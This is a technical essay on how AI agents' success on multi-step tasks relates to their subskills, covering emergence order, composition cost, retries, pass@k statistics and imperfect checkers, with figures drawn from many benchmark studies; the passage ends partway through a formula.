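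The index can also be used to estimate roughly how long the gaps last. Mistral 7B, with an index of 112, gets about half of the grade-school problems right, and DeepSeek-R1, with an index of 138, gets about half of the mock AIME right. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, so this 26-point gap is nearly two years of progress. At the non-reasoning models' rate of 6 points a year, it would be more than four years. These gaps are between whole benchmarks, which mix easy and hard questions, so the curve for a single skill may well be steeper.

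Results on individual tasks show a similar pattern. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the performance of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Its fullest model gives each system one ability and each task one difficulty, with the same slope for all, much like the ten skills above. Tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard on average for AI systems, so they tend to come within reach together. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the time a person needs, so tasks come within reach more in turn.

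### The order in which skills emerge

Liu and colleagues tested whether different models acquire skills in the same order, using 53 simple tasks and 38 composites built from them. They evaluated models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about twenty points within each model's first trillion tokens of training text. They counted a task as having emerged once accuracy passed 80%.

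Skills emerged in much the same order across models. The average rank correlation between emergence orders was 0.81 across 45 pairs of models, with a range from 0.64 to 0.93. The pairs came from ten models, one more than the nine in the main list. Copying text came first, then simple operations such as changing case, then word forms, then translation, and finally harder and composite tasks. This is evidence that the skills arrived at different times, because if they had all arrived together, their order would have varied randomly between models.

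The agreement depends on how one defines emergence. When Liu and colleagues instead defined it as the point where a model reaches a given fraction of its own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for some pairs it was below 0.1. They suggest that a weak model can reach 80% of a poor best score early on without being able to do the task. The fixed threshold is more relevant to composite success, because a product depends on each skill's accuracy, not on how close that accuracy is to its peak.

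Composites emerged no earlier than their components in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite came before one component, and in 3 before both. The count of 54 may overstate how well this pattern holds, because a composite that never emerged is given a date after the end of training, and most composites that involved spelling a word backwards stayed near zero throughout.

The three strongest exceptions all involved finding a first letter. This may be because the separate test of that skill, which uses whole sentences such as "the cat went up the tree", is harder than the same step in the composites, which use single words or names. A model can also sometimes guess the first letter of a translation without knowing the translation, since many English words and their French translations begin with the same letter. Either explanation would mean that the tests did not isolate the skills a task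 needs, not that a model can do the task without them.

Using tasks with similar internal representations in the model, Liu and colleagues could also predict how accuracy on a composite would develop. The average error was 13.5 percentage points larger when predictions used only simple tasks than when they also used other composites. This suggests composites share something their components lack, perhaps the need to combine skills.

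The study used tiny tasks and small models, and skills may not appear in the same order across successive AI systems as they do within a training run. But the result fits well with the benchmark data. If one ability drives progress and each skill has its own threshold, models will rank similarly from one skill to the next and will acquire skills in a similar order.

### What averages can hide

Most real tasks probably need skills with different thresholds, so the staggered schedule is the better default assumption. Under it, success depends mostly on the last skill to arrive, and average scores are least informative about that skill. A system that scores 95% on nine skills and zero on the tenth still averages 85.5%.

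Factor analysis can miss such a skill. If every model scores zero on it, the scores don't vary, so they can't be correlated with anything. A very strong common factor can therefore exist even when no model has a skill that the task requires. It is also hard to forecast when models will acquire such a skill. Ho and colleagues point out that the newest benchmarks have few good scores, which makes their estimated difficulty very uncertain and probably too high.

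Models also seem to share many weaknesses. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), the AI systems differed in overall level but had similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses. Factual memory and language were among the strongest abilities in most of them, while planning actions and keeping track of objects were among the weakest. Comparing models shows which are ahead overall, but it doesn't reveal weaknesses they all share. The gaps between abilities are even larger outside the usual benchmarks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 12% success rate for robots on real household tasks, at a time of rapid progress on software.

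A model can also be uneven within a single skill. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes a network that learned to predict a sequence in which each prediction required an intermediate sum. The network learned the sum well for some inputs and badly for others, which explained part of its failures at the prediction. A good average on a component may therefore help little with the particular inputs that a composite task needs.

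There are signs that a single number can't fully describe a model's ability, even on the skills that benchmarks cover. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and lower on a benchmark that tests recognizing places from images. Gemini models scored higher than predicted on the image benchmark. Zhu used models' other scores to predict how they would do on benchmarks of professional and agentic work. Three factors explained 81% of the variation, compared with 77% for a simple average. This advantage disappeared with some prediction methods, so the evidence for extra dimensions is modest.

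How much these departures matter depends on why there is a common factor. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability improves everything, from a "contingent" one, in which developers improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. If the deep explanation is right, a lagging skill should arrive when general ability passes its threshold, and the index gives some warning. If the contingent one is right, the skill may lag only because nobody has worked on it, and its arrival depends on when developers decide to do so and how quickly they make progress. In that case, past gains in other skills are a poor guide to how abruptly the lagging skill will arrive.

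## Subskills that get worse inside a larger task

Composition cost is the drop in a subskill's success rate when it becomes part of a larger task. For the baker whose icing gets worse late at night, the drop is 20 percentage points, which lowers the chance of a good wedding cake from 68% to 51% even if failures are independent.

Let ai be a subskill's success rate alone and pi its success rate inside the task, over all attempts. Then

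P(all) = (a1 × ... × an) × (p1/a1 × ... × pn/an) × P(all)/(p1 × ... × pn)

A tester who multiplies isolated scores gets only the first bracket. Composition cost makes the second bracket smaller than 1, while positive correlation usually makes the final ratio larger than 1, so the two effects can cancel. Suppose ten subskills each succeed 95% of the time alone but 90% inside the task. Multiplying the isolated scores gives 60% success, but composition cost lowers this to 35%. If performances also have a correlation of 1/2, success rises back to 60%, and the product model gives the right answer even though two of its assumptions are false.

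Composite scores alone therefore can't show whether a subskill gets worse inside a larger task. On *CDR-Bench* (2026), a test of cleaning up text, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 30% of single operations and 23% of multi-step recipes, although two independent operations at 30% would both succeed only 9% of the time. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of following several instructions at once, all 14 models scored above the product of their single-instruction success rates, by 3 points with two instructions and 6 points with three. The paper attributes this to some tasks making every instruction in them harder to follow. To measure whether a subskill gets worse, a test has to score the same piece of work both alone and inside a larger task.

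The effect on the curve depends on how the drop in subskill performance changes as models improve. If the larger task always takes one unit off each subskill's log-odds, a ten-part task reaches 10% success when each subskill scores 0.913 in isolation, and 90% when each scores 0.996. The rise from 10% to 90% still spans 3.20 units of log-odds, so it takes as long as before but comes later. Plotted against isolated scores, it looks more than twice as steep because it spans 0.083 instead of 0.195. If the drop shrinks as models improve, the rise does take less time.

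### Less reasoning for each task

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, ran a clean version of this test. For each model, they picked tasks that it had solved in all three isolated attempts, then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of them into a single prompt. The tasks were unrelated, so the model only had to answer them in order. They used new isolated runs as the baseline so that lucky successes in the first three attempts would not look like a decline when the tasks were combined.

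All eight models were less accurate on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, when the questions were given in sets, and accuracy generally fell further in larger sets. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points in sets of ten. If a model's accuracy on each question falls from 100% to 93% and its answers are independent, its chance of getting all ten right falls to 48%.

The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers used sets of six and included tasks that the models don't reliably solve. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics and MMLU-Redux contains exam questions from many subjects.

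| Model | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | −10.3 | −1.1 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.3 | −0.3 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | −9.7 | −1.0 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | −4.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| R1 Qwen 7B | −25.5 | −23.2 | −9.5 |
| R1 Llama 8B | −15.6 | −9.3 | −16.9 |
| R1 Qwen3 8B | −12.6 | −3.8 | −17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.9 | not tested | not tested |

The three R1 models, which learned to reason by imitating the larger model DeepSeek-R1, lost the most. Opus 5 lost less than a point.

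Li and colleagues' explanation is that models act as if they had a limited budget for reasoning. Nobody told the models to be brief, and most responses used less than a quarter of the available context. But the number of reasoning tokens per task shrank roughly as a power of the set size k, with a median exponent of −0.54. At that rate, each task in a set of ten gets 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Easy and hard tasks lost about the same proportion of their reasoning. Models could still solve tasks that needed little reasoning, but they often failed those that needed a lot. On two datasets of questions that take little reasoning, accuracy didn't fall, and for most models it rose.

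To test this, the researchers gave open-weight models one task at a time but cut off their reasoning at the length it had reached in the combined prompt. Accuracy fell, again most on tasks that normally take long reasoning. The drop was larger than in the combined prompts, presumably because interrupting a model's reasoning is worse than letting it plan a shorter answer. Shorter reasoning is therefore enough to cause losses of this size, but the test doesn't rule out other causes.

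The accuracy lost to composition also depends on training. In three successive versions of the model OLMo 3 7B, reasoning shrank at similar rates, but the final version, trained with reinforcement learning, lost much less accuracy than the other two. Different models also tend to fail on different tasks, so one model's accuracy loss is a poor predictor of another's. The correlation between the accuracy drops of two models averaged only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the same model at different set sizes.

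### Two skills in one call

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports a far larger drop in performance, for an unusual kind of skill. Each skill was a soft prompt, a block of 20 learned vectors placed in front of the input to a model whose weights stay fixed. One skill shifts a string of digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighboring digits, turning that result into 66747328. A separate group of skills edits the name or the total in a record. The models were small, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

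When the researchers loaded two skills into one call, average accuracy was between 0.9% and 7.6%, depending on the model and the type of skill. When they applied one skill, then passed its output to a second call with the other skill, accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%. (The lowest figure includes a skill that had failed to train properly. Without that training run, it is 98.1%.)

Correlation can't explain a gap this large. Every record-editing skill in the comparison worked at least 90% of the time alone. If two such skills kept those rates when combined, their failures could affect at most 20% of attempts, so at least 80% would succeed however the failures were correlated. The actual success rate was 1% to 8%.

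The skills depended heavily on the setting they had learned in. Leaving a gap of 20 empty positions between a digit skill and its input made 63 of 66 trained skills fail more than 80% of the time. Skills did combine well with operations they had met in training, and retraining them alongside particular partners raised median accuracy to 98.0% and 95.3% on two models. But each retrained skill had adapted to its particular partner rather than to the operation that partner performed. When the partner was replaced with a different block that performed the same operation just as well alone, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%.

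The effect is probably much smaller in ordinary AI systems. The models in the study answered without step-by-step reasoning, and most agents get their skills as text or code rather than as soft prompts. When the 7-billion-parameter record editor received written procedures with examples instead of soft prompts, one call came within 10 points of two calls for 17 of 29 pairs of skills. The study is better read as proof that a model can score nearly perfectly on isolated skills and still have near-zero success when it must combine them.

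### The same steps in a longer task

Many tasks are chains, where each step uses the previous step's result. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested whether the early steps of a chain get harder when the chain is longer. Each problem started with a digit, and each step multiplied the current value by one listed number and added another. The 48-step version of each problem began with the same 24 steps as the 24-step version. The model Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned on, attempted each of 100 problems eight times at each length.

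The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued to step 48. If the second half is as easy as the first, the product model predicts a success rate of 0.87², or 76%, for all 48 steps. The success rate on the longer task was already below 76% at step 24.

Repeats on two new sets of problems gave gaps of 14.0, 12.8 and 9.5 points. Zhao tested a second model, gpt-oss-20b, on chains of 48 and 96 steps because it did so well on short ones. The gap on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points. Some of the longer runs produced no readable answer, but the gap is still at least 22.8 points if all of those are counted as correct.

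A longer chain both lengthens the lists of numbers in the prompt and requires the model to produce more steps. To separate these effects, Zhao gave the model the long lists but asked for only the first half of the steps. On Qwen3-8B, in the experiment with the 9.5-point gap, the longer lists lowered performance by 11.5 points and asking for more steps lowered it by 1.3. The extra sentence telling the model where to stop seems to have helped slightly, which would explain why these losses add up to more than 9.5 points. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for 16.9 of the 31.5 points, or 54%, and asking for more steps accounted for another 11.4. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt, so the familiar difficulty models have with very long documents does not explain the drop.

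A shrinking reasoning budget doesn't explain the result either, because Qwen3-8B generated more tokens per step on the longer chain (195 instead of 144). When Zhao replaced the chain with unconnected sums, tokens per step fell from 54 to 48, as Li and colleagues would expect, and accuracy on the shared steps dropped by 3.6 points. Subskills therefore seem to get worse inside larger tasks for at least two reasons, and fixing one may not affect the other.

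All of this evidence comes from two models and one kind of arithmetic problem. It is an open question whether the opening steps of a long software project are harder than those of a short one, though a long project usually comes with more to read.

### Errors that stay in the context

Self-conditioning, the tendency of models to make more mistakes after seeing their own, also makes subskills worse inside a larger task. Sinha and colleagues measured it with a task that needs no planning, in which the model repeatedly looks up the number assigned to a word and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models they tested were almost perfect on the first step. But without reasoning, even the best one in their main comparison, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of being error-free after 15 turns.

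To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up histories containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even after an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, so almost all of their decline came from self-conditioning.

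At turn 100, Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning teaches models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing a pattern. Alternatively, the models may reason afresh at each turn because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the context.

In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), Qwen3-8B broke the rules of its task 49% of the time when it acted immediately and 6% of the time when it reasoned first, given identical histories. Filler text of the same length did not produce this improvement, and an accurate table of the current state lowered the rate only to 32%. The benefit of reasoning seems to come from working out what the history implies for the next action.

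Past errors can harm an agent less than a simple comparison of its runs suggests. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, ran Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent succeeded in 40% of the runs that had no failed actions, but in only 7% of those where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Hard chores cause both failed actions and failed runs, so to isolate the effect of errors, the researchers also paused runs partway, inserted failed actions that changed nothing in the simulated house, and let the agent continue. One inserted failure lowered success by 4 to 5 points, and three lowered it by 8 to 9. Neutral text of the same length also lowered success, and subtracting its effect left a drop of 1.9 to 3.8 points due to the errors themselves.

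Extra text can also hurt one subskill but not another. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed 400 records in a row, numbering each one. Without extra text, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. When irrelevant text preceded each record, the numbering went wrong in all 20 runs, while the error rate on the sums and codes in each record showed no clear change. In a follow-up, the experimenter changed one number in the model's output, and the model carried the mistake forward in all 20 runs. Reminding it of the correct number before each record fixed the problem within two steps. So a tester can't correct for composition cost by subtracting the same number of points from every subskill's score.

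### What splitting a task restores

If a subskill works alone but not inside a larger task, an obvious remedy is to run it in a separate call. This worked for the soft-prompt skills and for Zhao's chains. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 of a chain as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate returned to that of a short task.

Splitting a task can also cause problems. Zhao supplied the correct intermediate value, whereas an agent has to pass on its own result, which may be wrong. The transfer itself can fail too. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) compared data analyses done from one prompt with the same analyses split across several. Gemini Flash 3 produced all the expected files every time from one prompt but never from several, because the script for the second step always mishandled the file path.

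Suppose again that ten subskills each succeed 95% of the time alone and 90% of the time together. Splitting the task into ten separate calls restores the 95% rate for each subskill but adds nine hand-offs. If all failures are independent, splitting raises overall success only if each hand-off works more than 94% of the time.

Removing or correcting errors in the context within a single run carries a similar risk. In ALFWorld, deleting one failed action from the history raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points. But *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where cleaning the history lowered success from 50% to 44%. After an agent had entered a wrong value, the researchers edited its history to show the correct one but left the wrong value in the environment.

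Comparisons between one call and several can also overstate the benefit of splitting a task, because several calls often get more computation. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, a model solving two problems together could use up to 10,240 tokens in total, while a model solving them separately could use that many for each.

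Most benchmarks test one question at a time, in a fresh context with no other work to reason about. Their scores therefore better describe a system that splits its work perfectly into separate contexts than one that does everything in a single context. For the single-context system, the scores overstate accuracy on each subskill, and the overstatement compounds across subskills. A fall from 95% to 90% per subskill multiplies composite success by 0.58 with ten subskills and by 0.34 with twenty, unless positive correlation makes up for it.

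This means AI can also improve suddenly in a way that the missing-skill argument leaves out. A change in how a model works through a task can greatly raise its composite success while barely changing its scores on the separate subskills. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not reliably do even four steps of their lookup-and-add task in one turn. Its reasoning version, R1, could do more than 100, although looking up a number and adding it were not new skills.

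## Retrying a step or a whole task

The product model leaves out retries, which AI agents can often make. An agent whose code fails a test, for example, can edit the code and run the test again. Suppose the agent notices every failure and each new try succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before. Both assumptions are optimistic, since an agent won't retry after an error it doesn't notice, and an agent that failed once may fail again for the same reason.

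With up to r tries at a step, the step fails only if all r tries fail, which has probability (1 − p)^r. The chance of completing n steps is therefore

(1 − (1 − p)^r)^n

If the agent has to start the whole task over after a failure, each attempt succeeds with probability p^n, and r attempts give it a chance of

1 − (1 − p^n)^r

Both formulas reduce to p^n with one try but quickly diverge with more, as the results for ten steps at p = 0.8 show.

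| Tries allowed | Retrying each step | Retrying the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 66% | 20% |
| 3 | 92% | 29% |

To match three tries per step, the agent would need 23 tries at the whole task.

### Why saved work matters

An agent that retries single steps keeps its earlier results, so if it fails at step eight, it repeats only that step. An agent that starts over has to get the first seven steps right again, which happens 21% of the time.

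In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two subproblems that a model solves half the time each. If the model gets two runs at the whole task, the chance that at least one run solves both subproblems is 1 − 0.75², or 0.4375. If it gets two tries at each subproblem separately, its chance of solving both is 0.75², or 0.5625. The difference of 0.125 is the chance that one run solves only the first subproblem and the other solves only the second, so both subproblems are solved but neither run succeeds.

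The gap between retrying a step and retrying the whole task widens as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent keeps trying until it completes a task of n steps, each of which succeeds with probability p. If it saves the result of each completed step, it carries out n/p steps on average. If it starts over at every failure, the average is (p^(−n) − 1)/(1 − p). At p = 0.8, a ten-step task takes an average of 12.5 steps with saved results and 42 without. For twenty steps the averages are 25 and 429, and for fifty steps they are 62.5 and about 350,000.

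Liu and colleagues derive a more general version. If accuracy falls geometrically with task length, the work needed to reach a fixed reliability by starting over grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the results of completed steps are saved, the work grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, because the tries needed per step grow only with the logarithm of the task's length. At p = 0.8, a 99% chance of success requires allowing five tries per step for a ten-step task, eight for a thousand steps and twelve for a million.

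The steps don't have to be independent for this to work. If a try succeeds with probability at least p whenever all the earlier results are correct, the chain rule guarantees a success rate of at least (1 − (1 − p)^r)^n. These results are theorems, though, and the paper's experiments don't test them on long chains.

### When a step can be retried

The formula for retrying steps applies only if the agent can undo a failed step. A baker can replace a burnt layer but not a cake dropped at the venue, and an agent can't unsend an email. If one of the ten steps allows only a single try and the other nine allow three, the chance of completing the task falls from 92% to 74%. More tries at the other steps can't raise it above 80%, the chance that the single-try step succeeds.

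Undoing a step also means returning to the same starting point. Liu and colleagues assume that a rejected try changes neither the saved result nor the chance that the next try succeeds. But failed actions often leave something behind, such as an error message in the agent's context or a wrong value in the environment, and either can make the next try worse than the first.

The failure must also show at once. If it shows only later, the agent has to redo everything since the last point it knows to be good. Suppose the agent can check and save its work only after every m steps, and gets r tries at each block of m. Its chance of success is then

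(1 − (1 − p^m)^r)^(n/m)

With three tries per block, our ten-step task succeeds 92% of the time if the agent checks after every step, 79% if it checks after every two steps, 48% if it checks after every five, and 29% if it checks only at the end.

Finally, the agent needs enough budget left for another try. Reserving a fixed number of tries for each step is wasteful, because most steps succeed the first time. If the agent can use its tries on any step, 15 tries give it a 94% chance of finishing ten steps. That is slightly better than its chance with three tries reserved for each step, which could take up to 30 tries. With only 12 tries shared across all the steps, the chance is 56%.

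### Retries can make the rise steeper

Retries make task success rise more gradually with the step success rate p, but more steeply with the log-odds of p. The table gives the step success rates at which a ten-step task reaches 10% and 90% success.

| Tries allowed | p at 10% success | p at 90% success | 10-90 width in p | 10-90 width in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.794 | 0.990 | 0.195 | 3.20 |
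| Two per step | 0.546 | 0.898 | 0.351 | 1.98 |
| Three per step | 0.410 | 0.781 | 0.371 | 1.64 |
| Two at the whole task | 0.743 | 0.963 | 0.220 | 2.19 |
| Three at the whole task | 0.714 | 0.940 | 0.225 | 1.83 |

If every subskill gains one unit of log-odds a year, then with three tries per step the rise in the task's success rate starts 1.7 years earlier and takes 1.6 years instead of 3.2. The rise is shorter because, with three tries, halving the failure rate of a single try divides the failure rate of the step by eight. For very long tasks, allowing r tries per step divides the width of the rise, measured in the subskill's log-odds, by r.

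Letting an agent save its work and retry steps can also make its success rate jump without improving any subskill, as in the rise from 11% to 92% at p = 0.8.

Retries don't help if a skill is entirely missing, because the success rate stays at zero, but they help a lot if the skill is merely poor. Suppose a task requires ten subskills, and an agent has a success rate of 99% on nine of them and 5% on the tenth. It completes the task 5% of the time with one try at each step, and 37% of the time if it gets ten tries at the weak step. Provided that the tries are independent, the agent would therefore show some ability to do the task long before the tenth skill became reliable.

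### Hard tasks stay hard

Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of success on half of its tasks and a 5% chance on the other half, for an average of 50%. Three independent tries at each task would solve nearly all the easy tasks but only 14% of the hard ones, or 57% overall. If the agent had a 50% chance on every task, three tries would solve 88%.

The second try is much less likely to succeed than the first because most of the remaining tasks are hard. The agent succeeds on 50% of first tries but only 9.5% of second tries after a failure, even though its ability on each task hasn't changed.

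Tries at the same task can therefore be correlated across a set of tasks even if they are independent within each task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) model this in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* by giving each task its own success rate and treating repeated runs as independent once that rate is fixed. Running the same tasks more often gives a better estimate of each rate but gives no information about tasks outside the test.

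Two measures summarize repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a single task with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. A benchmark reports the average of each over its tasks. In the example above, pass@3 is 57% and pass^3 is 43%, so the agent's three runs on a task usually all succeed or all fail.

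Using the average success rate in these formulas overstates how much retries help and understates consistency. So although shared difficulty raises the chance that all the steps of one attempt succeed, it makes retrying the whole task less useful.

### From exponential gains to power laws

When problems vary in difficulty, the share left unsolved can also fall much more slowly with additional tries. On a single problem with success rate p, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks by the same factor with every try. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^k is 1/(k + 1), so 9% of problems are still unsolved after ten tries and 1% after a hundred. If every problem had a success rate of 50%, fewer than one in a thousand would remain after ten tries.

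Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, work out when this happens. Suppose the density of success rates near zero is approximately C p^(b − 1), where C and b are positive constants. Then for large k,

−ln(pass@k) ≈ C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, so that Γ(b) is just another constant. When few problems remain unsolved, the left side is about equal to the share that do. The formula is a power law, in which multiplying the number of tries by ten always divides the unsolved share by the same factor.

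After k tries, a model has almost certainly solved the problems whose success rate is far above 1/k and has probably failed on those whose success rate is far below it. The share of problems with a success rate below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b), so the unsolved share also falls roughly as k^(−b). Halving the unsolved share takes twice as many tries if b is 1 and four times as many if b is 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, showing that if average success follows a power law, there must be a tail of very hard problems with this shape.

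They checked the explanation on results from the Pythia family of language models on 128 competition mathematics problems. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of tries, but the average over problems followed a power law. The distribution of single-try success rates across problems had the predicted tail. Fitting that tail also forecasts the gains from further tries more efficiently than fitting a curve directly to average success. On simulated data, it estimated the power law's exponent with about a tenth of the error.

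If the model has no chance on some problems, success eventually levels off below 100%. A finite number of tries can't distinguish those problems from ones the model would solve once in a million tries.

### How similar repeated runs are

Repeated runs of an AI agent on the same task usually have the same outcome. In METR's data on software tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the AI system either succeeded every time or failed every time. A simple model predicts about 60%, on the assumption that runs are independent and that a system's chance of success depends only on how long the task takes a person.

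Part of the gap arises because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The researchers' fullest model allows for this, but it still includes a correlation between repeated runs, since a task may be easier or harder for a particular system than that system's general ability would suggest. The model therefore gives less weight to additional runs of the same system on the same task, because they add little new information.

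*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026; a different Nguyen) reports a similar pattern for a coding agent built on a small model, Gemma 4 E4B. The agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so all the variation between runs came from the other 35. Small models solve about a fifth of such tasks. If every task had a 20% success rate, about 21 would go unsolved in eight runs, and almost certainly none would be solved in all eight. Even with eight tries at each task, the agent solved only 45 of the 128 (35%).

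A larger study gives pass@k and pass^k for stronger agents. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, with ten runs per task for each configuration. When an agent solves a task in c of m runs, they estimate the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and the chance that all k do, as

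pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. They then average over tasks. The table compares the results for two of the agents with what would happen if every task had the agent's average success rate.

| Agent | One run | At least one of five, measured | At least one of five, if tasks were alike | All five, measured | All five, if tasks were alike |
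|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 88% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99% | 49.1% | 10% |

Five tries help, but by much less than the formula for identical tasks predicts. For both agents, the gain from allowing five tries is also close to the loss from requiring five successes. That is what one would expect if the tasks were spread evenly over a wide range of log-odds. In that case, allowing k tries raises average success by as much as adding

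1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(k − 1)

units to the log-odds of every task, and requiring k successes lowers it by the same amount. A second try is worth one unit of log-odds, and a fifth try is worth a quarter of a unit. On such a benchmark, retries bring the rise in average success forward but don't make it steeper, even though they do make it steeper for each task.

The result of a retry can depend on small accidents early in the run. In one case from the study, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on a change to the Django web framework began with the same 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The other searched a whole directory and succeeded. Both runs used temperature 0, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable.

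First-try accuracy is a poor guide to how much retries will help. Liu and colleagues gave a small version of DeepSeek-R1 three-digit additions in base 7. It solved 8% of them on the first try and 98% within 32 tries. When GPT-OSS-120B attempted pairs of competition mathematics problems, it solved 20% of the pairs in one run, 37% within eight runs and 38% within 128 runs. If all the pairs had been equally hard, it would have solved about 83% within eight runs. This comparison is rough because the sampling settings differed between single and multiple runs. Three-digit additions are probably much more alike in difficulty than pairs of competition problems, which would explain why retries helped so much more with the additions.

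Sometimes an agent fails repeatedly because it misunderstands what the user wants. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. In ten runs per task, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks, but every time on only about 36%. The researchers then let agents retry up to five times under different conditions. The table shows average success rates.

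| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, no retries | 57.6% | 70.2% |
| Retries after learning only that the run failed | 64.5% | 73.2% |
| Retries with feedback on what went wrong | 73.0% | 77.4% |
| Clearer instructions, no retries | 68.1% | 73.1% |

Claude did about as well in a single run with clearer instructions as in five blind retries, and GPT-5 did better in the single run. The feedback and the clearer instructions drew on information from the benchmark's scoring, which an ordinary user wouldn't have in that form. But users usually know what they meant, so asking them may be a better use of an agent's time than trying again.

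The strongest models are less consistent than their single-run scores suggest, even on questions that are easy for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) groups 544 such questions into families of four close variants, which differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single run. They averaged 85.8% when a model got credit for a family only if it answered all four variants correctly in four runs each. Small gaps between models also grew much larger on this measure. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single runs and 29.4 points behind on whole families.

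Most of the fall came from requiring every variant to be right, not from repeating the same question. The five models averaged about 97% on one run and 95.5% when all four runs of the same question had to be right. If the four runs had been independent, with the same success rate on every question, the average would have been 88%. Failures on different variants, by contrast, were close to independent. For the twelve best models, success on whole families was only 2 to 8 points higher than it would have been with fully independent failures.

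Asking the same question again therefore mostly gives the same result, while changing its incidental details is closer to a fresh try. This suggests that after failing, an agent should reformulate the problem before trying again. But Kelly and colleagues didn't test that directly, and the variants in a family sometimes have different answers, so they aren't always reformulations of one problem.

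## Telling right results from wrong: imperfect checkers and voting

Retrying helps only if something can tell a failed try from a successful one. To check its work, an AI agent may run software tests, have a second model judge the result, or reread its own output. Each of these checks sometimes accepts a wrong result (a false acceptance) or rejects a good one.

### The ceiling on retries

Suppose a worker gets a step right with probability p. A checker catches a share d of the wrong results but also rejects a share a of the good ones, and the worker tries again after every rejection. On any given try, the chance of a good result that passes is p(1 − a), and the chance of a wrong result that passes is (1 − p)(1 − d). A rejected try only leads to another try, so the odds that the accepted result is right are

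p(1 − a) / ((1 − p)(1 − d))

Checking therefore adds a constant, ln((1 − a)/(1 − d)), to the log-odds of success at each step. The table shows the effect on the ten-step task at p = 0.8, with unlimited retries and a checker that never rejects good work.

| Share of errors caught | Accepted step is right | All ten steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 11% |
| 50% | 89% | 31% |
| 90% | 98% | 78% |
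| 99% | 99.8% | 98% |

More retries can't raise these figures, because a wrong result that passes the check ends the search just as a right one does. Only a checker that catches every error removes this limit. Programs that check formal proofs come close, since they accept only valid proofs.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same ceiling, as well as the success rate when a step gets at most r tries:

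[p(1 − a)/s] × [1 − (1 − s)^r]

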